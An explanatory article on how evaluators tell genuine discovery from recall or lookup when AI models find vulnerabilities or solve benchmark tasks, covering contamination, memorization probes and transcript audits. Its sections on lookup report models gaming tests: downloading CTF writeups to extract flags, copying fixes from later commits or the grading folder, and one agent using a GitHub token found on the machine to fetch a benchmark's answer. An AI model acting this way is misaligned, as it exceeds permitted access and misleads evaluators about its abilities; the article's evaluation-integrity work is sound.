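# Telling rediscovery from discovery when AI models solve security and research problems

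## What separates a discovery from a remembered answer?

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can find and patch security flaws in software and prove mathematical theorems. They learn from very large collections of text, including source code, bug reports and research papers, and many can also search the web or open files while they work. A correct answer may therefore come from reasoning or directly from one of those sources, and it looks the same either way. Researchers who test models call part of this problem *contamination*, meaning the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data or working environment.

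Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of a program that reads image files. The model reports that one function copies the image's caption into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the caption's length, so a long enough caption overwrites the memory next to it. The model also supplies a *proof of concept*, an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it (here, an image that crashes the program). The tester confirms the crash, searches the web, and finds that somebody fixed the same bug years ago.

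Old flaws leave public records. The maintainers publish a *patch*, a code change that removes the flaw. Many flaws also get a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record per vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. There may also be a *writeup*, a published account of how someone found or exploited the flaw. All of this is ordinary web text, so a model's training data may well contain it.

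The answer is *recall* if the model produced it, or its decisive step, from memory of its training data. It is *lookup* if the model found it during the task, on the web, in the program's version history or in a file left in the workspace. It is *transfer* if the model recognized a known flaw in a place where nobody had looked for it. This could happen if the old fix belongs to a different program, from which this one copied the function long ago without the fix. A flaw found this way is a *variant*, meaning that it has the same cause as a known one but is in different code or in a copy of the same code. The answer is an *independent rediscovery* if the model read the function, noticed that nothing limits the caption's length and worked out the consequence, as the first finder did. A *discovery*, in the strict sense, is a solution that nobody had published before and that the model worked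 out without a source that contained it.

We cannot tell from a bug report alone whether a model discovered the bug or remembered it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. We can tell them apart only from the exam's design and what the examiner discloses about it. Models are harder to assess because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

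Dates help a little. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff* for each model, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. This date is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable" knowledge cutoff, up to which the model knows the world best, separately from the training data cutoff, although both are in June 2026 for that model. If a fix is years old, the cutoff cannot rule out that the model remembers it from training.

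### New to the world, or new to the model?

People often confuse whether anybody already knew the answer, which depends on the public record, with whether the model got the answer from a source, which depends on the model's own history. The usual security terms describe only the public record, not how a model arrived at the flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability not yet known to the software's maintainers, while an *N-day* is one already disclosed, and usually patched, but still present on some systems.

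| | The model worked it out without a source | The model took it from a source |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knew of an answer** | Discovery. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finds a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. | Unrecognized source. A paper in the training data settles a problem that everybody still lists as open. |
| **Somebody had published the answer** | Independent rediscovery. An AI tool reports a bug in Linux that the maintainers fixed a few weeks earlier, after the model's training ended. | Recall or lookup. Mythos Preview draws on published walkthroughs when it attacks an old Linux flaw. |

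*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenBSD flaw, which is in code from 1998 that tracks which pieces of a network transmission have arrived. The code checks the end of an acknowledged range but not its start, so an attacker can pick a start about two billion positions away and make a 32-bit subtraction overflow. Two conditions that should exclude each other then both hold, and the machine crashes. The model worked in a container with no internet connection, so it could not look up the flaw online. Anthropic's researchers argue that it could not have recalled the flaw either, because a bug nobody knew of cannot have appeared in the training data. That seems right for this flaw in this code, but someone may have published the same mistake in related code. The same question arises for any old system that shares ancestry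 with others, such as the FreeBSD file server for which the model also wrote an attack.

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, to walkthroughs that others had already published. They turned to zero-days because of these cases.

Independent rediscovery used to be rare in security work and is now routine. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most are correct. He adds that every day two different people now report the same bug, which had never happened before. Tom's Hardware describes maintainers pointing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. A fix that recent is unlikely to be in any model's training data, and someone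 whose tool had looked up the fix would probably not have reported the bug. Rediscovery is therefore the most likely explanation, though nobody seems to have checked case by case. The duplicates are also not independent of each other, since many people run the same few tools.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, between Google's AI bug finder, BigSleep, and Fuzzilli, a *fuzzer* (a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs and watches for crashes). Both search newly added code in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. The bugs reported overlapped by 25%, but in dedicated experiments the overlap was closer to 60%. Because a fuzzer doesn't draw on writeups, any flaw that both tools find can be found without remembered text, which makes it more believable that the model found it that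 way too.

The top right cell covers an unusual case, in which the source was in the training data but nobody had noticed that it answered the problem. This happened with some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, which were considered open even though an older paper already contained a solution. A model that connects the problem to the paper has done something useful, but it hasn't worked out the solution, and credit for the mathematics belongs to the older paper.

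Transferring a known flaw pattern to new code doesn't fit neatly into the table. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described in February 2026 how Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, searched for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. After fuzzing and reading the code both failed, the model searched the change history, found a past security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the flaw as a missing bounds check. The vulnerable call was previously unknown, but the model got the flaw pattern from the change history in its workspace, so whether this counts as a discovery depends on which of the two is being judged.

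### The counterfactual definition

The table's columns also hide a difficulty. A source may sit in the training data and play no part in the answer, because the model would have found the flaw anyway. What matters is the difference the source made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a definition. For a text *x*:

mem(*x*) = expected performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − expected performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

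The quantity that fits this problem is what Zhang and colleagues call *counterfactual influence*. It is a model's expected performance on an item when the item's source was in the training data, minus its expected performance when the source was not. The expectation is an average over many training runs, each on a different random part of the data. In their experiments, performance is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly. The source and the item can be different texts, such as a writeup and the flaw it describes. Memorization is the influence of a text on itself.

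A laboratory could train twenty versions of a model, ten with a writeup of a flaw in the training data and ten without it, and count how often each version finds the flaw.

| Invented case | Success with the source | Success without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A, one writeup | 72% | 18% | 54 points |
| Flaw B, one writeup | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Flaw C, four copies of the writeup, one removed | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
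| Flaw C, all four copies removed | 72% | 18% | 54 points |

For flaw A, about three in four of the successes (54 out of 72) depended on the writeup, assuming that reading it never makes a model worse, but nobody could tell which individual successes those were. Flaw B was just as contaminated, but the models hardly needed the source, so a success there is good evidence of ability. Flaw C shows why "the source" has to include every copy of the answer. If only one copy is removed, models can still learn the answer from the others, so the score falls to almost nothing even though they remember as much as before. Zhang and colleagues observed this effect among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the training set, where the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Applying the definition to a known vulnerability would therefore require removing the patch,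 the CVE record, every writeup and every paraphrase.

That is one reason hardly anyone measures this on a large model, but the bigger reason is the amount of computation required. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of their three datasets, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. These models had about 112 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by present standards. Comparing two models that differ in a single document is not enough, because the randomness of training hides the document's effect. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, shows that one pair of models can give an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Computation is a constraint even when researchers only adapt an existing model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, could hold each item out only five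 times. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method also requires the full training data, which the developers of the leading models do not publish.

One recent experiment comes close at a more realistic size. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model whose developers have released both the data and the recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data, and compared the result with the official model, which was trained on otherwise identical data. A single exposure raised the probability of each token in a new document by about 2% on average. Preprints that had stayed out of the training data also became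 more predictable, by about 4%, apparently because the altered run contained more texts like them. General familiarity with a field therefore had a larger effect than memory of the particular paper. Even with this near-perfect comparison, the researchers' basic test identified only 3.8% of the documents inserted once, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Standardizing the scores token by token and setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised that to 31.4%. Repetition made detection easier. When papers were inserted up to 32 times, the test began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures. A famous vulnerability has probably had more coverage than that. However, the experiment measured how predictable a text becomes, which is far from measuring whether a model can find a bug.

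Other researchers test a more practical version of the counterfactual. *Introducing talkie* presents language models trained only on English text from before 1931 and compares them with models trained on modern text, using a test of Python programming. talkie-lm, the project's page, lists a 13-billion-parameter pair with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. The old-text models cannot have memorized a Python solution, yet one of them, given a few example functions to learn from, wrote a correct program that decodes a message by shifting each letter back five places. But leaving out everything after 1930 removes all of computer science along with the answers, so the gap between the paired models reflects far more than recall. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a trained model forget only a known result and whatever leads to it, then testing whether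 it can derive the result again from basic tools, with a proof checker verifying the derivation. Success would be strong evidence of reasoning if the forgetting was complete, but failure would be harder to interpret because the procedure might also have damaged the skills that the derivation needs.

In practice, evaluators don't have a version of the model that never saw the source, so they use methods that approximate one. They read the logs of a run for signs of lookup, or they withhold information that an honest solution would require. A *time split* compares a model's results on problems published before and after its knowledge cutoff. A *canary string* is a unique random string placed in test files so that developers can filter the files out of training data and others can check whether they did. *Counterfactual perturbation* changes a known problem so that reasoning still solves it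 but a remembered answer helps less or not at all. *Provenance tracing* follows a solution back to the code, text or training documents it may have come from.

### How much of the answer was remembered?

Recall can also be more or less specific. In the case of the image program, a model might remember the exact code of the fix, or only that the program once failed to check a length, or only that C programmers often forget to check the length of text they copy. Carlini and colleagues give an example of the last kind. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for calls to functions known to be risky, found several uses of strcat in a row, and established that the combined text could overflow its buffer. The risk of using strcat is textbook knowledge, but the model still had to read some of OpenSC's code to find the overflow.

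*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) first tested fourteen models for recall by giving them only the input and output variables of a problem and asking for the best published formula. Of 118 tasks, all fourteen models recalled the formula in 11, none did in 46, and only some did in the other 61. The same task can therefore be a memory test for one model and a research problem for another. The study then altered known laws to create hidden ones. On the task built from the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, every model recovered the published form but none recovered the full hidden law, so recall gave them only part of the answer.

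General knowledge seems a poor reason to discount a model's find, since most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known classes of flaw, as Carlini and colleagues observe. An expert who has seen buffer overflows before still gets credit for finding another. Whether prior knowledge counts against a model could sensibly depend on the claim under test. Angulo and colleagues treat prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the capability claimed. If the claim is that a model can find bugs, knowing how strcat works is part of that skill, but already knowing that this particular line in OpenSC is broken would not be.

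### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend most directly on this distinction, because predicting how a model will do on software that nobody has examined requires its success rate without the source. In the invented example, a forecaster who used the 72% on flaw A to predict success on unseen flaws of that kind would overestimate it by a factor of four. For flaw B, the public figure would be nearly as good a guide as the true one.

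The same error affects benchmark scores. Many security benchmarks use *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), puzzles in which the player exploits a planted flaw to obtain a secret string called the flag. Players often publish their solutions, so an old challenge usually has writeups. A model that remembers more of these writeups than another can rank higher without being better at hacking.

An independent rediscovery is as good a sign of ability as a discovery, but credit for the result still goes to whoever published first. With transfer, the person who found the pattern shares credit with the model, because the model found a new place where the pattern applies.

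For some uses, it doesn't matter whether a model discovers an answer or remembers it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave models 18 published security patches for the Firefox browser and asked them to attack versions without the fix. The flaws were public by design, and the patches showed where to look. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour, when the corrected version of the browser was still 18 days from release. A user who has not updated is equally exposed whether the attacker's model reasoned or remembered. Recall is also enough for a defender if the model remembers an old fix and identifies that the company's copy of the code never received it.

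## Did the model look the answer up during the task?

Lookup is easier to check for than the other ways a model can get an answer from a source, because it leaves a record. Testers usually run the model as an *agent*, which issues a command, such as opening a file or fetching a page, then reads the result and chooses the next command. The software that carries out the commands, the *harness*, saves the whole exchange as a *transcript*. If the model copied a fix from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, the download will be in the transcript. Testers can also cut the network connection or delete the files that contain the answer, then see whether the model still succeeds.

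### Where the answers turn up

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks made out of old bugs. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of these benchmarks, the model receives a description of a bug and the open-source program as it was before the bug was fixed, and tests check the model's patch. One web search will often find the real patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a function that could read unlimited input in xz, a package for the Go language. After reading the bug report, the model fetched four web pages, the last of which was the official patch. It then wrote a fix that passed every test and cited the page it had copied from.

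CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), saw the same behavior on Cybench, a set of CTF challenges from past competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a writeup, searched it for text in the flag's format, and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 instead read newer versions of the code, either on GitHub or in the latest release, which it installed with a package manager.

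The answer may also be in the workspace from the start. Developers keep code in Git, a system that stores every change (a *commit*) ever made to a project. A benchmark sets the code back to the commit before the fix, but if its designers copied the whole project, the later commits are still there and a single command displays the fix. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured what this was worth on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks. They ran 13 models without internet access, with the public files and again after deleting everything later than the starting commit. Five of the models show the range:

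| Model | Solved with later commits present | Solved with later commits deleted | Difference | Solved after displaying the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 points | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 points | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 points | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 points | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 points | 0.21% |

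The last column is a minimum because it counts only one command applied to one commit, and a model can see the same change through other commands or in a neighboring commit. Most of the 13 models' scores hardly changed, so the leak matters mainly for models that often read the history. But instructions can also make a model do this. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to check the history before every edit, it solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% with the later commits removed.

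In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the software used to prepare another benchmark had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After they removed those commits from the other projects too, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

Models have also found fixed copies of the code in other places. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a model that copied the missing code from a build folder and, on another benchmark, from a parallel source directory. In an early version of Le and colleagues' harness, the model had administrator rights and could open the folder meant for the grading software. Its first six actions were all in that folder, and its patch matched the official one exactly.

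Sometimes the model gets the answer without looking for it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another training paper, lists 60 environments that returned the reference answer to the model in some form, mostly through feedback messages, data attached to tool results, and error messages. A reviewer who searches a transcript for suspicious commands would miss these leaks, because they are in the environment's replies.

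### How often does it happen?

Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 on CAISI's audit of its own past transcripts, which used AI reviewers because there were too many transcripts to read by hand. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Three reviewer models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged 5 or more. Staff then checked every successful case before reporting it. Supplying the intended solution helped a great deal on CTFs. Flags are hidden in so many ways in these challenges that the reviewers had been mistaking ordinary solutions for shortcuts.

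CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* for when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. This led to a success in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. The AI reviewers may have missed other cases. These rates are also averages over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5 and o3 accounted for all the Cybench cases, and o3 accounted for both SWE-bench cases, which were 2 of its 498 runs (0.4%).

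A separate audit of public agent benchmarks found that models had looked up the answer in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs. That is 3.4%, more than ten times CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts. If the models in CAISI's logs had solved a quarter of their attempts (an invented figure), 0.3% of all logs would be 1.2% of the successes. Differences in the models tested, their web access and the thoroughness of the review could account for the rest of the gap. The share of successes is the better figure for judging whether a particular success was honest.

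*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the developer's own audit, in which an AI judge flagged 24 of 500 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In four of the flagged runs, the model had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. One of these tasks was to recover data from a damaged database log, but the model accidentally deleted the log by opening the database. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the answer.

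At the other extreme, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, mostly from the web. The model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network.

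That drop is much smaller than 63% would suggest. Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but the score fell by only 14 points. If sealing the environment caused no other failures, the model could pass about three in four of those tasks without looking anything up. Testing whether the model needed the answer requires a second run without access, because the transcript shows only that the model saw it.

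These gaps also don't carry over well from one test to another. Jain found that sealing both channels lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that sealing the history alone lowered it by almost seven. The two teams used different harnesses, and Jain notes that prompts also affect the result, since the model tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

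### Search tools that return the test itself

A model with web access can also come across a test's answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the evaluation company Scale AI named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on general-knowledge and science benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

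To check whether questions with leaked answers were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. This result reflects the tools as they were in mid-2025 and is weak evidence of how those agents would behave now.

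Blocking one site is not enough. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a follow-up on six medical benchmarks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked for leaks on exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks. Their main agent retrieved answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks. On another benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Wang and colleagues compared questions that triggered a leak with questions that did not, and estimated that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. This assumes that both groups are equally hard, an assumption Han and colleagues' repeat test did not need.

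### Is it wrong to look things up?

Programmers and security researchers routinely look things up, so a test that forbids it may measure a way of working that nobody uses. Le and colleagues describe a case involving bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. An older bug had returned, and the bug report mentioned this. The model searched the history for the original fix and followed it almost line for line. The researchers point out that a developer would have done the same.

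As with prior knowledge, whether looking something up counts against the model depends on what the test is meant to measure. CAISI objects to models using information that would not exist in the situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer facing a new bug can read old commits, but the commit that fixes the bug doesn't exist yet. In its tests of attacks on known vulnerabilities, CAISI lets models download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers do, but forbids them to look up exploits or detailed analyses. CAISI's *Background* adds that it doesn't matter here whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

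A company that wants to know how fast attackers could exploit a published flaw should give the model web access, since attackers have it too. A test of discovery should block any source that contains the answer but allow programming manuals. The bluemonday patch, like the GhostScript find, is closer to transfer.

### Closing the channels

Evaluators can strip the version history in two ways. Gupta and colleagues deleted only what came after the starting commit, which leaves the model the context a real developer would have. Le and colleagues normally delete everything and start a new history with a single commit. This is safer, because deleting only the later commits would have left the older fix in bluemonday in the history, but it also removes legitimate clues.

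Models may turn to GitHub when the local project history has been removed. In one audit reported in *Avalon-M1*, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub after the developers had cleaned the local copy. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same behavior and reports that blocking GitHub's domain was not simple. Le and colleagues note that switching off the search tool doesn't help much, because a model with a command line can still download pages.

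Cutting off network access stops a model from looking up the answer, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adopts this for coding tests. In security tests, however, models use the internet to install software, read documentation and consult FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps break weak encryption. CAISI therefore permits package installation and a short list of approved sites. Jain's harness allows only package registries. Even with that restriction, evaluators need to pin package versions, because o3 got its answer by installing the latest release.

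Another approach is to forbid certain commands and check the transcripts afterward. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval and two history commands. Where an agent's settings can't enforce the history ban, any success that used either command counts as a failure. The rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to reproduce. However, it penalizes harmless uses of the history, and the web ban prevents the model from reading pages linked in the bug report.

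Automatic text matching has the opposite weakness, because it can miss answers that are worded differently. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten words in any of 50 cases. That rules out long verbatim copies, but the same check would miss a writeup that explains a flaw in plain English.

Date-limited search is a compromise meant to let the model read only what existed before the answer did, but in practice it often lets later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took nearly 400 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their listed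 date, some had the wrong date, and some old articles appeared beside links to recent news. For example, a 2017 page on North Korean missiles listed launches up to 2023.

Search rankings can leak later events even when every page returned predates the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", limited to the years before 2022, puts articles about conflict in the Middle East near the top, although the Hamas attack on that date happened in 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saving a copy of the web at the cutoff and searching only that.

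None of these measures affects what the model remembers. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), an audit by the security company Endor Labs, lists recalled patches as a separate problem from leaks in the workspace. The bugs in SWE-bench Pro are public, so Opus 4.8 may still have remembered some fixes from training when it scored 73.0% in Cursor's sealed environment.

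## Can a model answer without the information it should need?

A transcript doesn't show whether a model recalled its answer, so testers have to set up conditions that elicit recall. In a *memory probe*, they remove network access, tools and some of the information the model would need to solve the problem without recall, then check whether it still answers correctly. For the image program described earlier, a tester could tell the model that long captions crash the program and ask which function is at fault, without showing it any code.

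A correct reply wouldn't prove that the model remembers the fix. The function may have a name that is easy to guess, such as read_caption, or the model may know the program's code well without having seen the fix. A probe therefore needs a baseline, usually the same question about similar bugs that the model is unlikely to have seen.

### Three tests on SWE-bench Verified

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) ran three probes on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. In the first, the model receives only the project's name and the bug report, and must name the file that needs changing. The projects contain 764 Python files on average, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the path of a file in the real patch. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic got between 60% and 76% right, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. In 27% of the tasks,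 the bug report contains the file's path or an import statement that points to it. On the other tasks, o3 still scored 70%.

For the second probe, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the real patch had changed. They gave the model the bug report, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions in full. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also occur in the real, fixed version. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap of the eight models tested.

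| Source of the tasks | Right file, ten models | Right file, excluding reports that reveal it | Function overlap, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 50–65% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same 12 projects | 43–59% | 31–50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 46–56% | 31–47% | 13.9% |

The paper's text gives 53% as the highest file score on the other projects, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. Either way, knowing a popular project is apparently enough to name the right file about half the time. These projects include NumPy and pandas, and a programmer who uses them every day could also guess where much of their code is.

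Each model scored an extra 12 to 22 points on SWE-bench Verified, which Liang and colleagues attribute partly to memory of particular tasks and partly to a bias toward the 12 projects. Their figures support memory better than bias, because the models did about as badly on newer issues from those 12 projects as on issues from unrelated projects. But the SWE-bench Verified tasks may also be easier, since human reviewers chose the 500 tasks for being clearly described, and developers may have moved files in the newer code since the models were trained.

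The function test has a similar problem. Most fixes change only a few lines, so a model that remembers the old, broken function would also score well. Liang and colleagues compared each output with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output overlapped 6.2 points more with the fixed function than with the broken one. The model may have remembered the fix, or it may have repaired the bug from the description. On newer issues, which also came with descriptions, the outputs of six of the eight models were closer to the broken version. That makes memory of the fixes more likely, unless the newer bugs were harder to repair.

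The third probe is *prefix completion*. The model gets only the lines just before the part that the patch changed and has to continue the code. If it reproduces at least one changed block exactly, the task counts as compromised. This happened on 11.7% of tasks for o3-mini and 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A changed block can be a single line, and Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so we don't know how often the models would have completed such a line in code that wasn't in their training data.

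### Does the model remember the fix or the project?

Prefix completion is more informative when testers also try it on other code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models the first 40% of a changed block from its own benchmark and did the same with other code from the same projects. Three Claude models had memorized parts of the projects, but none completed the benchmark's patches more often than other code from before that model's knowledge cutoff. Without this comparison, testers could have mistaken the completions for evidence that the answers had leaked.

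Comparing bug collections can also help detect memorization. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), the model codegen-multi reproduced five-token sequences from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs, with 82% accuracy. There was less evidence of memorization for newer collections.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, allow for lucky guesses with a statistical test. They look for passages that recur in a project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the code before it. The model sees the code up to that word and has to supply it. If the model has never seen the project, it should still succeed at some small rate *P*₀, which was about 8% for Python and 20% for Java in their tuning experiments. The probability of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts by luck alone is:

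*p* = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) · *P*₀^*i* · (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*)

With 50 Python passages, a model would succeed on about four by luck. It would succeed on ten or more by luck only about 0.6% of the time, so a model that scored ten has probably seen the project. The formula assumes independent attempts, but passages from one project are only roughly independent, so Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates first.

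This test covers only whether the model was trained on the project. The method also checks for training on the fix, by looking at whether the fixed code was still in the public project at the model's knowledge cutoff. On three models with known training data, the combined method ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about nine times in ten. But even a correct verdict of contamination means only that the fix was in the training data, and a model can't always recall what it was trained on.

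### A probe for a known vulnerability

The same approach works for security flaws. Suppose a tester gives a model the name of an open-source project and a CVE number, and asks which function was vulnerable. The model has no tools, sees neither the code nor a description of the flaw, and is allowed to answer "unknown". The tester uses 50 CVEs from before the model's knowledge cutoff, 50 from after it in the same projects, and 50 made-up CVE numbers. The results below are hypothetical.

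| CVE numbers | Model named a function | Function was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real, before the cutoff | 48 | 20 (40%) |
| 50 real, after the cutoff | 46 | 4 (8%) |
| 50 invented | 45 | No right answer exists |

The model can't have memorized the recent flaws, so its 8% there must come from guessing. That rate is plausible because a few functions that read untrusted input often account for many of a project's flaws. Suppose the model has memorized a share *k* of the older flaws and guesses at the rest with the same 8% success. Then 0.40 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.08, which gives *k* ≈ 0.35, a little less than the raw score of 0.40.

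When given invented CVE numbers, the model still named a function 45 times out of 50, so an answer alone is almost no evidence that it recognized the number. If it names the same function for a real CVE and an invented one in the same project, that function is probably a default guess that doesn't depend on the number.

A fix can become public before its CVE does, so testers have to choose the recent CVEs carefully. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Go library cilium/ebpf, whose maintainers merged a fix a week before CVE-2026-10722 was published on June 3, 2026. A model with a training cutoff between those dates could have seen the fix.

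Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT with 100 real and 100 invented CVE numbers. They asked it to describe the flaw behind each number, and one evaluator judged whether the description was believable. ChatGPT wrote believable descriptions for 96% of the real numbers and 97% of the invented ones. Of the descriptions for real numbers, 95% had nothing to do with the actual flaw.

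ChatGPT remembered almost nothing by that measure, but when the researchers showed it the real advisories and asked for their numbers, it gave the right one 94% of the time. If the advisories didn't include their own numbers, ChatGPT could go from the text to the number but hardly ever from the number to the text. A probe that tests only one direction could therefore badly underestimate what a model remembers.

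He and colleagues instead showed two models up to 16,000 characters of vulnerable code from each of 100 tasks, with no description or patch, and asked for the CVE number only if the model recognized that specific case. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct number 10% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%. CVE numbers are practically impossible to guess, so the correct answers are strong evidence of memory. But a model could remember how a function was fixed without knowing the number, so the share of flaws it remembers may be higher.

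The flag in a CTF is hard to guess for the same reason. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only the descriptions of reverse-engineering challenges, in which the player has to work out what a compiled program does, and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, a competition for students. No model produced a complete flag from another set, NYU-CTF. When partial matches of four characters in a row were counted, Opus 4.7 reached 25.9% on picoCTF, but this is weaker evidence because picoCTF flags often contain readable phrases related to the challenge.

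### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the benchmark had faulty tests, and models had seen solutions in training.

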